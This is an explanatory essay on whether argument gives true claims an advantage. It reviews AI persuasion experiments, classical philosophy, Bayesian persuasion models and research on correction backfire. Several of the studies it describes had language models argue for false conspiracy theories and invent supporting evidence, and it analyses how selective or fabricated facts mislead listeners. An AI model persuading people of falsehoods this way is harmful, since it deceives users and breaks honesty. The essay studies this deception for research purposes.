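# Does argument favour truth when AI systems argue for false claims?

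## What does it mean to say that argument favours truth?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for almost any position on request. Researchers have used this ability to test the old idea that argument works better for whoever is right. In the simplest version of the test, one model talks for a few minutes with one person who is undecided about a claim. The researchers randomly assign the model to argue for the true side or the false side, and they ask the person before and after the conversation how likely the claim is to be true. The truth advantage is how much further people move toward the model's side when that side is true than when it is false, other things equal. It could be zero or negative.

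The idea that argument favours truth is much older than AI. John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) both defended free discussion partly on the ground that it leads towards truth, and the phrase "marketplace of ideas" expresses the same thought. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, offers more recent terms for it. Alexander was replying to writers who despaired of persuading people with facts after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump, and who recommended storytelling and emotional appeal instead. He objected that those methods, like violence, are symmetric weapons, which work as well for one side as for the other. For example, a health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from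 asbestos.

An asymmetric weapon is one that is "stronger in the hands of the good guys", by which Alexander means the people who are right. Logical debate is the main example, because logic, properly done, can prove only true things. (Strictly, it also needs true premises, and a persuader who may invent evidence has no shortage of false ones.)

Alexander claims that truth has an advantage only under ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and these may never occur in real life. Even the essay's minimum standards for a productive debate are demanding: both people have chosen to be there, each accepts that the other might be right, no audience is judging who wins, and they stick to one subject. Debate that meets these standards still works "glacially slowly" and brings only partial victories. Alexander calls truth "a weak signal" that many people together may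 detect, although each of them alone barely can.

A weak signal might still be useful when many people judge the same claim. If 10,001 people judge it independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 times in 100. This result depends heavily on independence. If they had all taken advice from the same persuasive source, they would tend to make the same errors, and the majority might do little better than a single person.

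In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander asked whether rational debate might inherently lead people astray on some issues. The wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, records a similar warning from the writer Davis Kingsley that a method can be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side.

The AI experiments drop most of Alexander's conditions. One party is instructed to win, and in several studies it is allowed to lie. If truth had no advantage in these experiments, that would not refute Alexander, who never claimed it had one in such conversations. It would suggest that any advantage truth has in argument depends on both parties arguing in good faith.

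### Four claims in one phrase

Alexander's essay begins with conversations between two people and ends with the better side winning across a whole society. Getting from one to the other involves several different claims, and evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that the same speaker, addressing the same kind of listener, will move them further when arguing for the true side than for the false one. This is hard to test with human speakers, since people argue better for what they believe and know about. An AI persuader, meaning a language model instructed to move a person towards an assigned position, will usually argue either side. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the claim, which they called the "truth advantage", in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They registered it as a hypothesis before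 they analysed any data.

A different claim is that truth wins when people hear both sides. This could hold even if a lone persuader were equally effective arguing for true or false claims, because an opponent can point out an invented statistic that the listener would have missed. Researchers test it by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Neither result shows what happens when someone talks to one chatbot and hears no opposing argument.

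Argument could also favour truth by producing true beliefs that last longer than false ones. The two might be equally easy to produce yet fade at different speeds, perhaps because later experience supports one and not the other. Only a follow-up can detect this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, went back to their participants after ten days and again after two months, but their AI argued only against conspiracy theories. A full comparison would also measure how well false beliefs produced by argument last over the same period.

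The broadest claim, and the one Milton and Mill cared about, is that truth prevails in a society over time. Whether it does depends not only on the strength of arguments but also on who can afford to speak, how often they repeat themselves and what listeners pass on to others. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large political experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that in real political life many messages compete and people can avoid or ignore the sources they dislike. Truth could have an advantage in single conversations and still fail to prevail in society if the false side had ten times as many chatbots. Conversely, a society might sort true from false quite well through courts, laboratories and newspapers even if no single conversation favoured either.

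Most of the evidence from AI bears on the narrowest claim, the one about a single persuader.

### The standard experiment

Jones and colleagues describe the usual method as asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, letting a language model try to change their view, and asking again. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used this method in four experiments with 3,996 Americans and randomly chose which side the model argued.

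Each participant reads an explanation of what a conspiracy theory is, names one they are unsure about, and gives reasons both for believing and for doubting it. A language model condenses the answer into one sentence, for instance that the government spreads chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant rates this sentence on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rate it between 25 and 75 continue. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory, so if an AI argued believers out of it and sceptics into it, the results would mix those differences with the effect of truth. Starting everyone near the middle removes this problem, but the results then apply only to undecided people.

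The survey software then randomly assigns each person, with equal odds, to one of two groups. The AI argues against the theory in the debunking group and for it in the "bunking" group, a term the researchers coined. Because assignment is random, if the groups differ in how much their beliefs change by more than chance could plausibly explain, the conversations must have caused the difference.

In both groups, the AI persuader received the same written instructions, except that the target was reversed. It had to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, and persist if the person wandered off topic. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed it to invent evidence.

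The participant's description of the theory served as the opening message, so the AI could address that person's reasons from the start. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, depending on the experiment. They then rated the sentence again.

Because the study set out to mislead people, it ended with a debriefing. The consent form had already warned that some information might be inaccurate. In the debriefing, everyone in the bunking group read that the AI might have used fabricated claims. They then talked with a fresh model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false statement in it. After that, they gave a third rating.

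Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) varied this design in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave people a ten-question quiz with money for correct answers, and randomly chose for each question whether the persuader would argue for the correct answer or an incorrect one. The same person could therefore get honest advice on one question and be deliberately misled on the next.

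### Reading the numbers

Belief change is the second rating minus the first, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. In the first of the four conspiracy experiments, debunking lowered the average rating by 12.1 points, or 22 per cent, from a starting level of about 55. Points in one study therefore can't be compared directly with per cent in another. To compare debunking with bunking, researchers reverse the sign for debunking, so that a positive number always means movement toward the position the AI argued for. If debunking moved people by 12 points and bunking moved them by 10, the truth advantage would be 2 points.

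Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 60 per cent of people give an answer and later 66 per cent do, the share has risen by 6 percentage points, or by a tenth of its original value. Many authors also use the term for movement on a 0 to 100 rating scale. Jones and colleagues used a 200-unit scale from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, and halved every change to make their figures comparable with those from other studies.

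A control group shows how ratings change when nobody tries to change them. In the 2024 debunking study, the control participants talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters, or the American medical system. Such a group is needed mainly because of regression to the mean. Any slider rating contains some noise, so a study that admits only people with ratings above 50 will include a few who happened to rate high that day, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever the AI does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) added a control conversation to one of the experiments in *Just the Facts* to rule this out.

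The bunking experiments had no control group because earlier studies with this method had found essentially no change in theirs. That is reasonable, but drift in the ratings would distort the truth advantage more than it would distort either effect alone. If ratings fell by one point regardless of the arguments, debunking would look one point stronger and bunking one point weaker, so the measured truth advantage would be two points too high. Including people from both sides of the midpoint should keep the drift small.

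Quiz studies often report a compliance rate instead, which is the share of answers that match the position assigned to the persuader. This rate is harder to interpret, because people may give the matching answer without any help. Suppose 60 in 100 people would get a question right on their own. A persuader with no influence would still score 60 per cent when arguing for the right answer and 40 per cent when arguing for the wrong one. The gap of 20 percentage points would look like a truth advantage but reflect only what people already knew. Liu and colleagues therefore had a fifth of the quiz takers in their main study work alone, as a baseline.

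### Which side is the false one?

All of this assumes that somebody knows which side is true. In the conspiracy experiments, "conspiracy theory" is a good but imperfect stand-in for "false claim". The term covers any theory that two or more actors secretly coordinated to bring about something of public interest, and some such theories are correct. In the 2024 study, 1.2 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that unambiguously happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control research. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI system with web access check the theories their participants named, it classed 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true, with the rest in between. The average results therefore mostly reflect arguments about false claims, although a given participant may have been arguing about an open question, such as whether COVID-19 came from a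 laboratory.

A subtler difficulty is that the true side in these experiments is nearly always the official side as well, because conspiracy theories contradict the publicly accepted account by definition. People may react to an argument because it is official or familiar, regardless of whether it is true.

Using questions with known answers avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In a trial run people got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, so on average they were not already inclined towards the correct answer. But such questions don't matter to the people answering them in the way that who killed President Kennedy matters to some people's view of the world.

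Studies of political opinion are important and include the largest experiments on AI persuasion, but they cannot measure a truth advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults, and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made, but this did not test whether the positions themselves were true. A chatbot arguing that Britain should spend more on defence may get every figure right or every figure wrong, and the position is still not true or false in the way that a statement about the moon landing is. Some philosophers hold that political questions do have correct answers, but there is no agreed list of those answers that an experimenter could use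 to label one side true and the other false.

The same limit applies to the election experiment that Vargiu and Nai discuss, in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Fact-checking found more inaccurate claims from the chatbots on Trump's side. But each chatbot was arguing for a preference, and preferring a candidate is not a factual error. Comparing how many voters each side moved would therefore test a more accurate advocate against a less accurate one, not truth against falsehood.

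## Why might argument work better for true claims, and why might it not?

Aristotle argued in *Rhetoric* that true things naturally tend to prevail and are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He thought people have enough natural instinct for truth that they usually arrive at it, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly. His claim therefore applies to speakers of equal skill, and an AI persuader that argues both sides roughly meets that condition.

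Aristotle did not expect truth to win with every audience or by every means of persuasion. He wrote that even the most exact knowledge will not easily convince people who cannot follow instruction. He also named three sources of persuasion: the speaker's apparent character, the audience's emotions, and proof or apparent proof. Only proof gives truth an obvious advantage, and he came close to calling character the most effective of the three. A chatbot that sounds like a patient expert will sound like one whether its claim is true or false.

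Plato had put the opposite case some decades earlier in *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment they had refused from his brother, a doctor. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to concede that this holds only before a crowd of people who know no medicine. Socrates concludes that the orator does not need the truth, only "some device of persuasion" that makes him seem to know better than the experts. He also argues that nobody could teach so many people about such weighty matters in a short time, so oratory leaves them with belief but no knowledge.

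The patients in Gorgias's anecdote presumably did need the medicine, so his skill at persuasion helped them believe something true. But the same skill might have worked equally well for a quack.

Aristotle and Plato could both be right if argument gives true claims a large advantage among people who know something about the subject and almost none among people who don't. The instinct for truth that Aristotle describes needs some knowledge to draw on, and Plato's orator wins only when his listeners have nothing to check his claims against.

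In *Areopagitica*, an attack on the licensing of books before publication, Milton asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" His encounter has both sides present, so his claim is about debate rather than a lone persuader. He allowed that even then, truth can at first look less plausible than many errors to people swayed by prejudice and custom. He also didn't want the encounter open to everybody, since he refused to tolerate Catholicism.

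Mill went further in *On Liberty*, calling the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He argued that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will usually stop either from spreading.

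Mill was writing about persecution, so none of this contradicts Aristotle on argument. Mill thought truth's real advantage was that people generally rediscover it. Persecutors may extinguish a true opinion many times, but over the ages it will generally keep being rediscovered until it reappears at a time when it can survive. Presumably this happens because the evidence for a true claim remains there to be found. This advantage works over centuries, so it gives no reason to expect truth to have an advantage in a ten-minute conversation.

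### People as judges of other people's arguments

Aristotle asserted that people have an instinct for truth, but he didn't test this. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) argued for something similar in *Why do humans reason?* According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only secondarily for thinking alone.

The theory starts from the idea that people will stop listening if speakers can exploit them without consequence, so listeners need some way to filter what they hear. They can adjust how much they trust a speaker according to the speaker's competence and goodwill, or check whether a message fits what they already believe. When a speaker wants to convey something that the listener would not accept on trust, the speaker can start from premises that the listener does accept and show that they support the conclusion.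 The listener can inspect the steps, and so can accept a useful message from someone she doesn't fully trust.

If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be bad at producing arguments but good at judging them. They should look for whatever supports their own view and not try very hard. When they judge other people's arguments, they should be demanding, to avoid falling for poor ones, but objective enough to recognise a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike. Mercier and Sperber say that skilled arguers are not after the truth, so any advantage for truth would have to come from how listeners judge the arguments.

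There is good evidence that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones when the outcome matters to them. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, which Mercier and Sperber recount, participants heard arguments for making final-year students take a comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. The strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones on participants whom the exam would affect.

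A well-known puzzle shows the same ability. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In a later review, *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) reported that on problems like this, people's confidence in a wrong answer did not affect how likely they were to change their minds after seeing an argument for the right one.

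The most striking results come from group experiments, in which people typically solve a problem alone, then in a group of four or five, then alone again. The final solo attempt shows whether they understood the answer or merely went along with it. Psychologists say that "truth wins" in these groups, meaning that once one member has understood the problem, she can convince the rest.

A common test of this is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10 per cent of people solve the task alone. Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached 80 per cent.

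That figure is higher than "truth wins" alone can explain. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem, only about 41 per cent of groups of five will contain a solver. Perhaps the people in the group study were better than average at the task. But Mercier and Sperber also describe groups in which nobody began with the right answer, and the members reached it by keeping the correct parts of several partly wrong answers.

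Deference to whoever seems cleverest probably does not explain why groups do well on the Wason task. In the transcripts, most participants gave up their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. Deference would not work very well anyway, because general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. Greater effort in groups is also an unlikely explanation, because groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and paying people to try harder does little for their reasoning.

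These results may carry over only partly to a conversation with an AI persuader, because the experiments used problems with a demonstrable answer, where people had everything they needed to check the argument. Mercier charts gains from discussion of up to threefold for such problems, but only up to 1.3-fold for detecting lies, forecasting events, medical diagnosis and similar tasks. Most disputed claims about the world are more like diagnosis than like the card problem. For example, a listener who hears that a secret memo from 1974 admits the whole plot can judge whether such a memo would support the claim, but she can't tell from the conversation alone whether the memo exists.

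Mercier adds that dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, even if only an interest in having accurate beliefs. A persuader instructed to win shares no such interest with its listener. Mercier also argues that people often resist a good written argument because nobody replies to the objections they think of. For example, written messages in favour of flu vaccination had little effect, but discussion with experts raised support significantly. A chatbot can reply to every objection, which should make it more persuasive whether its claim is true or false.

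### What a listener should infer from an advocate

Probability theory allows a more exact statement of what argument can do to a careful listener. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 per cent is odds of 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of encountering it if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then says:

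posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If several pieces of evidence are independent, the listener multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of each. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 moves someone from 50 to 60 per cent.

When evidence comes from an advocate, the listener has observed that a speaker with these aims chose to present it. The ratio she needs is the probability that the speaker would present it if the claim were true, divided by the probability if it were false. Suppose she knows both probabilities and her prior is reasonable. Can a clever speaker still lead her away from the truth?

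On average, no. The economists Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, showed that the expected posterior probability of whatever is actually true is never lower than its prior probability. The proof is short. Call the prior probability of the true state p and the posterior after some message m. By Bayes' rule, that message is m/p times as common when the state holds as it is overall. Messages that raise belief in the truth are therefore more common when it is the truth, and messages that lower it are rarer. Working out the average gives

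expected belief in the truth = p + (variance of m) / p

and a variance is never negative. An individual listener may still be unlucky and end up further from the truth than she began.

The result concerns beliefs, but a persuader may care more about what people do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the difference with a prosecutor and a rational judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what to investigate, but he must report the full outcome. His best choice is a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

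Of 100 defendants, the test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent for each of these 60 and convicts them all. Her beliefs have become more accurate, since her average confidence that an innocent defendant is innocent rises from 70 to about 79 per cent. But her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody, and she now convicts 30 innocent people. A persuader can thus get the actions it wants from a perfectly rational listener without making her beliefs less accurate on average. Results on a belief slider may therefore differ from results on a quiz, where people have to choose an answer.

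Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, most advocates can hide an unwelcome result, and economists model them separately. Frechette (2017) sorts the main kinds of model by whether the listener can verify what the speaker reports and whether the speaker has committed in advance to a rule for reporting. In disclosure models, which go back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, the speaker makes no commitment and may stay silent, but anything they report is verifiable.

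Silence doesn't protect a speaker from a suspicious listener, who assumes that whatever is withheld is unfavourable. If people selling used cars each have an inspection report that they may show or withhold, the sellers with the best reports will show them. Buyers then assume that anyone who withholds a report has a worse car, so the sellers with the next best reports gain by showing theirs, and so on down. In the end only the sellers of the worst cars withhold their reports, and buyers can tell that those cars are the worst.

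In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts found that a sophisticated listener who is well informed about the issue and the speaker's interests may not need to hear from a second, competing advocate. If the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between advocates is not generally enough to bring out the truth.

### Twenty facts and room for five

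A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the listener allows for selection. Suppose twenty independent facts bear on a claim, such as the results of twenty small trials of whether a drug works, and each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true side. A favourable result is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. On average, the true side has twelve facts it can use and the false side has eight.

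A speaker now argues for one side, honestly but selectively, in a conversation with room for five facts. The true side has at least five favourable facts 99.97 per cent of the time and the false side 94.9 per cent of the time, so a speaker for either side can nearly always fill the conversation with them.

A listener who starts at 50 per cent and takes the five facts at face value multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times. Her odds reach about 7.6, so she ends at 88 per cent whether the claim is true or false.

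Her arithmetic would be correct if the speaker were a neutral informant. Someone who picked five of the facts at random would find all five favourable 7.8 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 1.0 per cent of the time if it were false, a ratio of about 7.6. But an advocate presents five favourable facts whenever they exist. The probability of hearing five favourable facts is then 99.97 per cent if the claim is true and 94.9 per cent if it is false, a ratio of 1.05, and a listener who knows this raises her confidence in the claim only from 50 to 51 per cent. Her mistake was about how the speaker chose the facts, and she could have made it while judging every fact correctly.

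The informed listener learns a lot only when the speaker runs out of supporting facts. If an advocate has room for five facts but can find only four that support the claim, the other sixteen must count against it, and the listener's belief in the claim drops below 1 per cent. This happens to advocates of false claims in about one conversation in twenty, and almost never to advocates of true ones.

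The more facts a speaker has room to present, the more likely they are to run out of favourable ones. The table gives the average final belief in the speaker's claim when the speaker presents as many favourable facts as will fit and belief starts at 50 per cent.

| Room in the conversation | Listener ignores selection: claim true | Listener ignores selection: claim false | Listener allows for selection: claim true | Listener allows for selection: claim false |
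|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 facts | 88.4% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| 10 facts | 98.1% | 94.7% | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| All 20 facts | 98.9% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 25.5% |

For the listener who ignores selection, the truth advantage is 0.4 points in the short conversation and only about 4 points when there is no limit, because hearing eight facts that all support a claim convinces her nearly as much as hearing twelve. For the listener who allows for selection, it grows from 2.6 points to 49. Allowing for selection helps her much more when the advocate has time to present every favourable fact. Used-car buyers can treat silence as bad news because a seller with a good report could have shown it. When an advocate stops after five facts because the conversation is over, the lack of time can explain why the other fifteen went unmentioned.

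Adding an opponent does not automatically help. If each side presents five facts, they cancel, and even the listener who ignores selection is back at 50 per cent. Only when both sides go on until they run out does she hear twelve facts against eight and arrive, correctly, at about 84 per cent. A free and open encounter of the kind Milton imagined would have to be a long one. (This simple model leaves out rebuttal, by which an opponent can reduce the weight of a fact instead of merely matching it with another.)

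The example also gives every fact the same strength, whereas real evidence varies in strength. Suppose the true side had one fact with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A competent speaker would present it first, the listener's confidence in the true claim would rise from 50 to 99.9 per cent, and none of the false side's facts could match it. The card problem and the bat-and-ball problem are like this because a few sentences of explanation settle them, which is probably why groups reach the right answer so reliably in the experiments. The false side does best when the evidence consists of many weak and mixed indications.

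The numbers twenty and five are also unrealistic. A chatbot can make far more than five claims in ten minutes. But a much-discussed event such as the Kennedy assassination has left thousands of documents and witness statements, enough for either side to keep citing evidence for far longer than anybody will talk to a chatbot.

### When the speaker can invent facts

So far both speakers have been honest about each fact. If speakers may invent facts, the one arguing for the false claim never runs out of facts to cite. The listener who believes everything then ends at 88 per cent every time, and the truth advantage of 0.4 points disappears.

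The listener who allows for selection now learns nothing. She is certain to hear five favourable facts whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 50 per cent. Economists call this cheap talk, because the listener can't verify what she hears and the speaker has made no commitment about what to report. Complete distrust protects her from false claims, but it also means an honest speaker can't convince her of true ones.

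In a short conversation, letting the false side invent facts gives it little more to say, because in 95 per cent of cases it already has enough genuine facts to fill the time. When there is room for ten facts, it has enough in only 24 per cent of cases. Invention should therefore matter more in long conversations, if only the number of facts counts. But a liar can also choose how strong the invented evidence is. One fabricated fact with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as a confession by one of the conspirators, raises a trusting listener's confidence in the false claim from 50 to 91 per cent, more than five ordinary genuine facts would.

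Checking could restore an advantage to the truth. Suppose a listener spots each invented fact one time in five and dismisses the speaker as soon as she spots one. A speaker who uses five invented facts will avoid dismissal only 33 per cent of the time, while one who uses five genuine facts will always avoid it. Mercier and Sperber describe this kind of check against existing beliefs, which works only if the listener already knows something that the invention contradicts. Plato's crowd, which knew no medicine, would have caught nothing. Even a listener who catches every invention can be misled by a selection of genuine facts. The true side has 50 per cent more material than the false side, but a short, one-sided conversation may not exhaust either supply.

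## Do facts change people's minds, or do corrections backfire?

Truth can have an advantage in argument only if evidence moves people towards the claims it supports. During the 2010s, many journalists came to believe that evidence against a cherished opinion often strengthens that opinion. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail*, by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010). They reported that correcting a false belief sometimes led people to hold it more strongly, and called this a backfire effect.

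Their participants were undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news article in which a politician said something misleading about a current political issue. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also included a correction. The students then rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 to 5. They did not rate it before reading, because Nyhan and Reifler thought a first answer would anchor the second.

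The first experiment, in 2005, had 130 participants. The article quoted a speech in which President George W. Bush mentioned the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. Among students who were not conservatives, 22 per cent of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 13 per cent of those who read one. Among conservatives, 32 per cent agreed without the correction and 64 per cent agreed with it.

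A second round in 2006, with 197 participants, gave mixed results. A correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired. Among conservatives, 67 per cent of those who read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36 per cent of those who didn't read it. But in a simplified version of the Iraq experiment, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Another correction addressed the false belief, more common among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when in fact he had only restricted federal funding for it. This correction worked on moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. A fifth, of a claim in a Michael Moore film, produced no significant results. In all, two of the five corrections backfired.

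Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who are given an unwelcome correction look for reasons to reject it. If they look hard enough, they may end up with more reasons in mind for their original belief than they had before.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. The first experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the rise from 32 to 64 per cent amounts to about five people. The wording may also have mattered. Students rated a statement that Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A student could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree with it.

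### Looking for the effect again

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting misleading claims on 52 polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. According to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 per cent of the issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives.

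The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier version of the study, covering 36 topics, had found one backfire. It was again about Iraq's weapons, and it disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply. Nyhan and Reifler's own backfire result had also disappeared when they simplified their experiment, although they changed several things at once and public opinion about the war was shifting too.

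Imprecise measurement can also produce an apparent backfire. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then again three weeks later. One claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. After first rating each claim, people in the correction group read a short explanation of why it was false, while the control group read nothing.

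The researchers counted how often a rating rose by two points or more. In the first of their two experiments, this happened in about 13 per cent of cases after a correction. Anyone looking only at this group might conclude that corrections backfire on one person in eight. But ratings rose by that much in 24 per cent of cases in the control group, where there was no correction to backfire. (Repetition probably explains part of this rise, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have met it before.)

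Noise can have this effect even when a correction works on everyone. Suppose a correction lowers each person's real belief by exactly one point, but the ratings before and after it each contain random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 8 per cent of people will then give a second rating at least two points above their first.

If noise causes apparent backfire, it should be most common for claims that people rate inconsistently, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it was. Differences in how consistently the control group rated the claims accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in backfire between claims in the first experiment and 53 per cent in the second. Corrections of claims that people considered important or had strongly believed were no more likely to backfire, although we would expect them to be if counter-arguing caused backfire.

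Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepted that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate. Nyhan also cited two meta-analyses (pooled results from many experiments) that found corrections moderately effective. Corrections were less effective on real political issues, and the averages may be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

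Corrections may still backfire in some cases. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections on people who hadn't first been shown the false claim. When participants had reason to distrust the correction, they relied on the false claim more in their written answers, though not on rating scales. One participant reasoned that since "they" denied that a sports arena had caused a government deficit, the arena probably had caused it. This reasoning can be rational, because a denial from someone you believe is a liar can be evidence for what they deny.

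### Opposed groups move in the same direction

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments to test whether showing the same evidence to two opposed groups pushes them further apart, as it would if unwelcome facts made people hold their views more strongly. Nyhan cites the experiments as evidence that information tends to produce parallel changes across political groups. Coppock later argued more generally, in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), that people on both sides of an issue move a little towards what the evidence supports, and by similar amounts.

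People can move in parallel, all shifting in the direction the evidence supports, and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. Suppose one person thinks a claim 20 per cent likely and another thinks it 80 per cent likely. Both then learn a fact that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 33 per cent and the second to 89 per cent. Both have responded correctly, but they are still 56 points apart, down from 60.

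Psychologists who study motivated reasoning doubt that people treat evidence so evenly. They argue that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly because they want to protect a conclusion or their standing in a group. Some early results fit this view. In three of Nyhan and Reifler's five experiments, corrections worked best on people whose politics they suited. This effect is weaker than backfire, but it could still keep corrections from persuading the people who most need them.

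Larger studies give this objection only limited support. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, tested 21 false claims on 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Corrections made both Republicans and Democrats more accurate. They changed the two parties' beliefs about equally when the false claim suited Republicans. When it suited Democrats, they changed Democrats' beliefs more than Republicans', although motivated reasoning should have made Democrats resist.

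The source of a correction may matter less than one would expect. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that openly partisan fact-checkers reduced false beliefs, whichever side they favoured. Their warnings worked better on falsehoods that suited the reader's politics, presumably because readers believed those more to begin with, which left more room for correction.

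Political loyalty does affect what people initially believe. *Would I lie to you?* attributed false statements to British politicians and then corrected them. In the first experiment, belief in the statements fell sharply after the correction, whether or not the politician belonged to the participant's own party. In the second, participants believed falsehoods more when they came from politicians on their own side.

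A defender of motivated reasoning can reply that the bias affects what people do with a fact after they accept it. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated a factual belief but then assigned blame for the fact according to their politics, or questioned the credibility of what they had learned. For example, a government's supporters might admit that unemployment has risen and blame the previous government. (Whether careful thinkers are especially good at such manoeuvres is a separate dispute.)

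Unequal responses to a correction don't prove motivated reasoning. Someone who sincerely considers a fact-checker unreliable should change their mind less than someone who trusts it, and Republicans tend to trust fact-checkers less. To separate motive from prior belief, an experiment would have to vary what people want to be true while keeping their expectations and trust in the source the same.

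### Comparing falsehoods with their corrections

People might respond to falsehoods as much as they do to corrections, so evidence that corrections work doesn't establish that truth has an advantage. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) measured both effects in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, testing 22 fact-checks in all. On a 5-point scale, reading a falsehood raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. Reading a fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59 points, over eight times as much.

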